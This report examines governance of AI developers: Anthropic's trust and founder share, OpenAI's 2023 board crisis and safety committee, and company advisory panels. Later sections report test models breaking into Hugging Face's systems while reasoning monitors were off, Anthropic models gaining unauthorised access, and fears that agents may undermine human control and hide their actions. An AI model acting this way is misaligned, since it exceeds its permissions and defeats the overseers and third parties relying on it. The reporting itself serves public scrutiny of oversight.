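The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust, and a later draft added the founders' Class F share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. The share always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

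The Class A stock carries the other 49.9% of the vote, and the founders also own some of it. Each has about 3.2% of that stock, so each has another 1.6% of the vote personally, the figure that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. If all seven cast all their votes the same way, they control about 61% of the vote on general matters.

The Class F share has no expiry date, but if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without paying for it. The trust's share would remain. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A newcomer who won every contested seat would need at least two elections to replace four of seven directors.

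### Seven seats and the director in the middle

The prospectus cover describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. La Nación reports that the trust elects three directors by itself, and that the stockholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1%, elect another three. The exception is the seventh director, whom the trust nominates but who can join or leave the board only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

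Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill it, but exempts companies in which one holder or group has most of the votes.

Four votes make a majority. If the trust's three directors always vote together, and so do the stockholders' three, neither group can win alone. Any two of the three sides, counting the seventh director as one, can outvote the third.

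The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures voting power by counting how often a side is essential, meaning that a winning combination would lose without it. Four combinations can win:

- The trust's directors and the stockholders' directors, where both sides are essential.
- The trust's directors and the seventh director, where both are essential.
- The stockholders' directors and the seventh director, where both are essential.
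- All three sides together, where nobody is essential, because any two would be enough.

That makes six essential places, two for each side, so each side has an index of one third. The seventh director therefore has as much power with one vote as either group of three has with three.

The trust used to be stronger on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October, describes a trust that elects four of the seven directors and a published charter that does not require anybody's consent. Four directors voting together would have had an index of 1, and the others 0.

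But one of the four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he would have decided any matter on which the three remaining trust directors disagreed with the other three. The trust went without its majority for about five months because it did not use its right to appoint a director.

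### Why the blocs may not hold

The calculation assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they have no duty to do so. All seven must balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Gadinis notes that the trust cannot determine its directors' everyday decisions. If it disagrees with them, it has to go to the effort of removing them, and it may be unable to remove a majority.

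The directors whom the trust elects may also favor the stockholders because, unlike the trustees, they can own shares in Anthropic. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, holds 9,410 shares. He also set up a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving, that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. The fund's profits would go to charity.

The result changes a lot if one side is less united than the other. Suppose one of the trust's three directors starts voting independently, while the stockholders' three still vote together. There are now four sides, with three, two, one and one votes. Counting as before gives twelve essential places, of which the stockholders' directors have six.

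| How directors vote | Trust's three, in total | Stockholders' three, in total | Seventh director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups vote as blocs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One trust director breaks away | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| All seven vote independently | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |

The stockholders' directors seem more likely to stay united. Two of the three are Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who run the company. The trust's directors come from outside the company, and Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was partly meant to bring in people with independent views.

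The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely and takes the motion as given. In practice, managers write most of what a board votes on. If they hold back proposals they expect to fail, as Aghion and Tirole warned, the seventh director might have a lot of influence without casting a deciding vote.

### Who can change the trust's powers

Anthropic's trust was an experiment, and the company wanted to be able to change it if it went wrong. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to do so. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also impose a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last option a failsafe, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Neither the company nor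 its lawyers gave the size of that supermajority in their public accounts.

Critics thought that the failsafe might make the trust powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, raised concerns about investors' power over the trust. Its sequel, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware. Changing the trust's position in the charter required a vote that met the "Transfer Approval Threshold". The writer was slightly reassured but kept the original concerns.

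By October 2026, the charter that loops read had no provision for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that might commit the trust to choosing directors in a certain way was not public either. Loops hoped that the share offering would make both agreements public.

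After reading the prospectus later that month, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. Early critics worried that outside investors could undo the trust. If thezvi is right, the founders and employees it is supposed to check now look more able to do so than outside investors such as Google and Amazon, whose Class N stock does not normally vote.

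### Founder control at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by describing them in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX's share offering in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk.

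Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, and at least four must agree. A single founder's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they can vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A stockholders, according to the final prospectus as reported in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The public investors would then choose the three directors.

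A shareholder who holds most of the votes for every seat on a board has a power index of 1 in every election, and no other shareholder has any power. Anthropic's founders have that kind of power over three seats and, through the nominating committee, probably a veto over a fourth.

The main argument for founder control at a developer that expects to give up revenue for safety is that it protects the company from investors who want fewer precautions. But shareholders sometimes want more precautions, and a founder with control can ignore them too. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

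### The companies' case and the critics'

Anthropic justifies its trust by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal has for people who are not party to it. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain over price, the public cannot charge a company for the risks it creates. Anthropic thinks that AI may create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and that ordinary corporate governance will handle them badly because it makes directors answer only to stockholders. The trust is meant to act as a different kind of stockholder, but Anthropic did not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

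Stability was the other selling point of Anthropic's trust. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But a trust that can never cause such a crisis also cannot act quickly against managers, which worries critics.

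Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also doubts that people inside Silicon Valley's echo chambers would ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

As written, OpenAI's rules are better than Anthropic's in some respects. OpenAI's committee can stop a release directly, while Anthropic's trust can only choose the people who might stop one. OpenAI's directors must disregard profit on safety questions, but Anthropic's must balance profit against the mission. OpenAI's overseers also make the final decision about what information they reasonably need, whereas Anthropic may refuse a trustee's request if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit to the trust.

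The two companies also differ in who can enforce their commitments. Two attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises, but Anthropic's trust agreement lets only the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders go to court to enforce the trust. However, Anthropic's trustees have no seats on the company's board and no stake in its success, while nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors help run the business they oversee.

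Going public has given outsiders at least one new source of information about Anthropic. Gadinis expects the company to disclose much more in response to investors' questions than it did when it was private, and thinks the added disclosure could matter as much as the formal structure.

### Where the documents stop

OpenAI's committee has an approval right "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, but the memorandum does not describe that practice. The contract that spells out the right must go to California's attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it. Finding out whether managers wait for the committee's approval or merely tell it their plans would require the minutes or accounts from people who were in the room.

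Staffing is a similar problem. *OpenAI Report Card* interprets the agreement as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the closest clause in the memorandum is the Foundation's right to call on the company's people and research. In November 2025 a coalition of critics questioned whether a few part-time directors could do the committee's work. The agreement doesn't show how many engineers, if any, the committee has borrowed since then.

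A charter can be misleading when read alone. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's rules provided for four trust-elected directors out of seven, so a reader would have concluded that the trust controlled the board. But the board had only three trust-elected directors because the trustees had left a seat empty. The charter doesn't include their reason. They may have been looking for the right person, waiting for the share offering, or in no hurry because they agreed with the managers.

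## How boards behaved when tested

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Five days later Altman had his job back, and only one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat. The company's legal documents do not explain this result, because a nonprofit then controlled OpenAI and, as Time points out, its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

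### What OpenAI's directors did not know

The directors' main complaint was that they were not properly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had more than once given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified by video in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial in which Elon Musk accused Altman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. This worried her more because she expected the stakes to get a lot higher.

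Much of what the directors knew came from executives who had fallen out with Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, and that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board had no staff of its own to investigate. If the executives had got on better, the directors might never have learned enough to act.

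OpenAI's account is different. After Altman returned, a new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. Asked at the 2026 trial whether he was trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", and he conceded that he had at times in his life not told the truth (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)).

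The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors can have grounds for concern about unreliable reports on safety procedures without having found an unsafe product, because such reports would keep them from finding one. So the firm's conclusion that safety worries did not cause the dismissal does not settle whether the directors were well informed about safety. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with each complaint.

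### Why the dismissal did not hold

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had offered them jobs. Time adds that venture capitalists pressed for Altman's return, and that employees held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, a value his dismissal seemed likely to wreck. If the employees had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

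The directors also did little to win people over. They gave no detailed reasons in public during those five days, so employees deciding whether to sign the letter had only a sentence about candour to weigh against their jobs and savings. Even Murati, the board's first choice to replace Altman, was in touch with him. During the dismissal he texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

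The board's silence and the employees' shares both help to explain the outcome, but one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more. If the board had published its evidence, it might have kept much of the staff, or the shares might have decided the matter anyway. Silence is the more hopeful explanation for people who design boards, because a board can prepare its case in advance but cannot easily stop employees from working elsewhere.

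Fortune likens OpenAI's old structure to that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent directors kept their powers after Unilever bought it. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that those directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and could not easily be removed. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds during Unilever's dispute with the directors. The comparison fits OpenAI's charter better than it fits what happened, since most of OpenAI's directors were gone within a week even though they were also hard to remove on paper.

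### Two formal requests for delay

Since 2025 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had a narrower task than the old board and the right to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, gave the clearest public account of its work when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Many other times, he said, its requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model, and the company had not pushed back.

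Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging but says outsiders don't know when or why the committee used its powers.

The informal delays may be better evidence of influence than the formal ones. They match a case in Aghion and Tirole's model in which directors who know little refuse to approve anything until managers prove that it is harmless. Asking for more data takes little expertise, but judging it takes a lot more, and Kolter's testimony doesn't show how well the committee could do that.

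The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may defer to the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept, such as two more weeks for a model whose tests were running late. A delay that managers resisted would be more informative, but no such case is public.

### A committee without visible staff

The committee had four members in November 2025, all part-time directors, according to Fortune. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They build guardrails, run evaluations, train models to follow human values, write the specification of how models should behave and investigate problems. Four directors with other jobs can read only a small part of what 200 specialists produce, so they depend on someone to choose what reaches them.

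Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired several people to give out grants. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. The company must lend the foundation staff on request. Borrowed engineers would be better than none, but they would be overseeing their own employer.

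Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, described it as a "grantmaking organization", and said that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a reasonable answer about research, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit was not designed to do safety research. But an overseer that relies on the company to ensure safety still needs someone to check whether the company does.

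OpenAI's main safety procedure, the Preparedness Framework, is also out of date about the committee's powers. It sets the rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and it dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of employees, to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It also mentions the committee's oversight of decisions by the company's leaders, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not added the committee's power to stop a release, which the attorneys general negotiated. This may be only a clerical delay.

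### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI knew beforehand:

- **May:** A team noticed agents behaving in an unexpected way, but did not understand the significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
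- **4 to 7 July:** After another incident, the company applied a patch and resumed the tests.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face published an account of the attack, which it had also reported to law enforcement. OpenAI had gone a week without realising that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. If nobody did, its members could not have acted, whatever their powers, and the remedy would be better reporting. If somebody did, the members knew about the problem and let the tests continue, and the remedy would be bolder or more expert members.

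Better reporting might have achieved little, though, because managers did not know much either. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, and the company itself had failed to learn what its models were doing. Overseers who only receive a company's reports cannot make up for that, so they would need to ask which systems no one is monitoring.

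The breach also took place during internal testing, while the committee's best-known power applies to releases. The committee has a wider right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but outsiders have not seen the contract that defines this right, so they cannot tell whether the company needed the committee's approval to restart a risky test on 7 July.

After the breach, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Four weeks after the disclosure, the public still did not know what OpenAI had asked the models to do (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation.

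### Who decided on the pauses

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the following months. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top danger level in the Preparedness Framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. Astra had played no part in the breach. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that many tasks involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to stricter security. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating the company's most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

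It is unclear whether the committee caused these pauses. Axios attributes the August slowdown to the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. Managers had plenty of reasons to stop without any push from directors, including the risk of another embarrassing breach. But an outsider couldn't tell if they had instead stopped because four directors were about to insist.

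Astra also gave the committee an obvious occasion to use its power before a crisis. The framework had no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but did not do so in time. In August it said it would update the framework, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company was working out its safeguards as it went along. A committee that was following the framework closely could have asked for the missing safeguards months earlier. Perhaps it did, and managers were slow. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the committee either approved the launch or let it go ahead.

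### Paul Christiano's reasons for joining

Paul Christiano, a technical expert, joined the committee and the foundation's board in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argues that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate this work within 18 months, and his own guess ranges from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve the systems that do the research. He thinks this might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind modern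 language models, was invented nearly a decade ago.

Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. Christiano worries that this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done, and he thinks recent incidents have made the worry more than theoretical. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That implies an average of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He says the numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

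He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, partly by slowing down when necessary. He says his decision is not an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Christiano can check the expert's figures himself, which the residents of Providence could not do. That should make the committee more likely to be informed, though one person who can read the test results is no substitute for a staff with time to read them all. The appointment also deprives the US government of some of his expertise. Christiano is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models, and he has agreed to stay out of everything there that concerns OpenAI and out of all model evaluations.

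Christiano wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet apply that standard to the committee, because its requests and the company's answers are mostly private.

### Anthropic's trust and its empty seat

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no recorded episode like OpenAI's. In 2023, Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust reached a majority in under three, though it started late. An earlier version of the body was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, who runs a data-software company, joined only in 2024. Reed Hastings of Netflix and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed him. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined after them, the trust's choices held four of the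 seven seats (Anthropic).

The majority did not last. Kreps resigned in May 2026, leaving a seat empty, and loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest. The company was not always clear about which directors the trust had chosen. Its announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention that the trust had chosen him, and loops worked this out by elimination.

None of the four directors is an AI researcher. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company shows a sceptical regulator that a product is safe. That may be more useful to a board than knowing how to train a model. He also used to chair the American drug industry's trade association, so he has experience of representing companies'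 interests on regulation. Studies of directors in other industries are a better guide than his career to whether such expertise changes decisions.

The trustees' backgrounds have shifted in the same direction. The first five included Christiano, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, and the heads of two global health and development charities. Matheny and Christiano left within a year. The trust later added Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank (Anthropic); Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic (2026)); Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four are distinguished and have experience of large public institutions or science, but since Christiano left, the trust has had no well-known specialist in the technical problem that worried him.

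The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's managers. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the trust as advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, and such advice would normally stay private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a stronger body that can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. Loops read the charter and found a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If the trust also has an undisclosed veto, it could have used it without anyone outside knowing.

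Two events in 2026 may have tested the trust while the seat was empty. In July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The public does not know what the trustees learned about this or when. Then the terms of the share offering probably gave the founders a veto over the trust's fourth seat.

The trustees may have thought losing this power was reasonable for the sake of stability, bargained for something in return, or objected and lost. Their response would be the best evidence so far of how much real authority the trust has. If they didn't object, they may have thought the power unimportant, but if they tried to keep it and failed, they are unlikely to win an argument about a model.

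### What METR saw that the public did not

Anthropic gave its trust the job of worrying about extreme events. In 2023 the company gave the example of making sure that its leaders carefully evaluate models for catastrophic risks. In October 2026 METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined one of those evaluations in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It reviewed the conclusion in Anthropic's published report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

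METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters to anyone deciding whether to approve the next model, because good safeguards may still work on a more capable system, but limited capability gives less reassurance as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

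METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves credit for showing the examples to a critic, since a developer that wants outsiders to believe its favourable findings has to let some of them see the unfavourable evidence. But it is unclear which version the trustees and directors read. If they saw the public one, they probably had too much confidence in the monitoring. If they saw the examples, they knew what METR knew months earlier and could have pressed managers about it. METR's is a single review, and another reader might have found the examples less worrying. Giving the public version to several experts and the full version to several others would show how much the withheld material changes people's minds.

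### Cases are few, and interested people tell them

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two companies with unusual structures, and most of it from moments when something had gone wrong. Google, Meta and xAI have ordinary corporate boards or belong to companies that do, and no comparable record exists of how their directors handle the safety of AI models.

What becomes public also depends on chance. Without Musk's lawsuit, Kolter would probably not have described the two formal requests, and outsiders would have known only that OpenAI's committee had the right to make them. No Anthropic trustee has testified in court, so Kolter's testimony does not show that OpenAI's committee is more active than Anthropic's trust.

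Most of these accounts come from people with something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after the dismissal. Musk, whose lawyers used McCauley's testimony, owns a rival developer. Kolter was describing the success of his own committee, and the new board that published the summary of the law firm's review had good reason to want the matter closed. The lawyers behind Not For Private Gain had fought the restructuring before they assessed its results. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a press release or a podcast because witnesses face cross-examination and a penalty for lying, but memory and self-interest affect it too.

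The most effective oversight may leave no trace. A committee chair can phone a manager and get a test added to the schedule without the request appearing in any minutes. A manager who drops a plan because the committee would object may never mention it to anyone. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how and when the committee used its authority, how it learned of incidents, and what staff and budget it has. A record of each request and what managers did next would capture some of the phone calls, but not the plans that managers dropped before asking.

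## Advisory panels that companies appoint

Most outsiders who advise AI companies can only give an opinion, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt. How much an outside panel's opinion counts depends largely on what the company promised when it set up the panel. The table compares seven arrangements, two of which are borderline cases. Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras rather than large AI models, and the Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that technology companies founded and that campaign groups can join.

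| Panel | Who picked the members | Who funded it | What members could see | Did the company have to answer? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers (2016–18) | DeepMind | DeepMind | Staff, documents, and a security audit they ordered | No | DeepMind closed it |
| Google's ethics council (2019) | Google | Google | Nothing; it never met | No | Google cancelled it after nine days |
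| Axon's ethics board (2018–22) | Axon | Axon | Some product plans before launch | No | Nine members resigned |
| Partnership on AI | Organisations join as partners | Mostly its corporate members | What the companies chose to share | No | Access Now left in 2020; the rest carried on |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission (2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Views from community groups | No | It reported in three months |
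| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (2025– ) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Briefings from product teams | No | It continues, with fewer listed members |
| Meta's Oversight Board (2020– ) | Facebook and the first co-chairs, whom Facebook chose | A trust that Meta pays into | Case files, answers to questions, some internal data | Yes | It has funding through 2028 |

### Four early cases

In 2016 DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, appointed a panel to review its health team, DeepMind Health. That year the press revealed that a London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers had unusually good access. They could question staff, hire outside experts and publish reports that the company did not control. In their 2018 report, they warned that DeepMind might gain excessive monopoly power in health care. That November DeepMind moved its health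 team into Google and closed the panel, saying that a structure built for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one. Nobody has shown that the criticism caused the closure, but the reviewers' access did not protect the panel from a reorganisation.

Google announced the eight members of its advisory council on 26 March 2019. One of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had time to advise on anything. Google's staff had the leverage in this dispute, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

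Axon's board had a better record at first. In 2019 it advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company consulted it about a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools, which went much further than the trial the board had rejected.

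Within days nine members had resigned and Axon had paused the project. They said they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. Smith said the drones were an idea rather than a product, and that it was unfortunate the members had withdrawn before Axon could address their questions. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had apparently been willing to accept it but objected to how Axon then behaved.

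Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it did not find that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on some uses of face recognition, which the partnership would not demand of the companies that funded it. No company visibly changed its behavior when Access Now left.

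### OpenAI's commission and its council

In April 2025, while trying to restructure, OpenAI appointed a commission of community leaders to advise its nonprofit. The members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a Californian health foundation. OpenAI asked them how the nonprofit should use its money to help communities. OpenAI and two attorneys general were to settle the contested question of whether the nonprofit should keep control of the company. The commission reported in July, and within days OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for community organisations. OpenAI appeared responsive, but it had little reason to resist advice on the question it had chosen.

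Ross then joined the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which OpenAI announced on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The announcement does not mention pay. A later version lists six members, without the two from Stanford and Oxford, and gives no reason for the change.

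The council's first known clash with OpenAI began hours after the company introduced it, when Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, which surprised his own staff (The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*). Council members expressed strong reservations. In January 2026 they met company representatives and learned that OpenAI was going ahead.

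OpenAI's advisers were unanimous and furious in opposing its plan to allow X-rated talk, according to *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The advisers warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the sexual content. One adviser, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

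OpenAI argued that it should treat adults like adults. Some of its staff also worried that a ban on erotica relied on the same logic that people once used to ban LGBT content. A spokeswoman described the planned chats as smut rather than pornography, and said the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and would monitor long-term effects. Altman has suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

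In March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it was giving priority to other products. The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. One problem was that the system for guessing users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate that high could have let in around 12 million of them.

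OpenAI overruled the council's objections, then delayed the feature for reasons that may have had little to do with the council. Its next decision would be stronger evidence of the council's influence. A better age check would address the council's worry about minors but not its worry about adults who become dependent on the chatbot. If OpenAI launches the feature as soon as the age check works, the worry about dependence will not have affected whether it launched, although it might still have shaped the safeguards.

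### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the most developed panel of this kind, and the only one in the table that can require a company to act. Facebook, now Meta, announced the board in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The board reviews posts and the rules for posts, so it cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model.

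The Oversight Board's rulings are fairly clean evidence of influence, because the user has already lost within Meta and the company's decision would otherwise have stood. They are also rare. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Meta often changes its decision once the board selects a case. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta reverses itself after learning that the board has picked up the case.

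Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot withdraw money it has put in, even if it dislikes a ruling. It promised $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The annual report describes one contribution of $30 million in 2024, while MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* describes the same pledge as at least $30 million a year for three years. Meta's latest contribution, in 2026, was $13 million.

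The trust protects the members while its money lasts, but Meta decides whether to refill it. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Its sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases. The next month Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced additional funding and wrote that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The announcement doesn't contradict the report, since it includes no commitment to fund the board after 2028. In *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, the law professor Evelyn Douek makes the general point that the board has power over Meta only as far as, and for as long as, Meta permits it.

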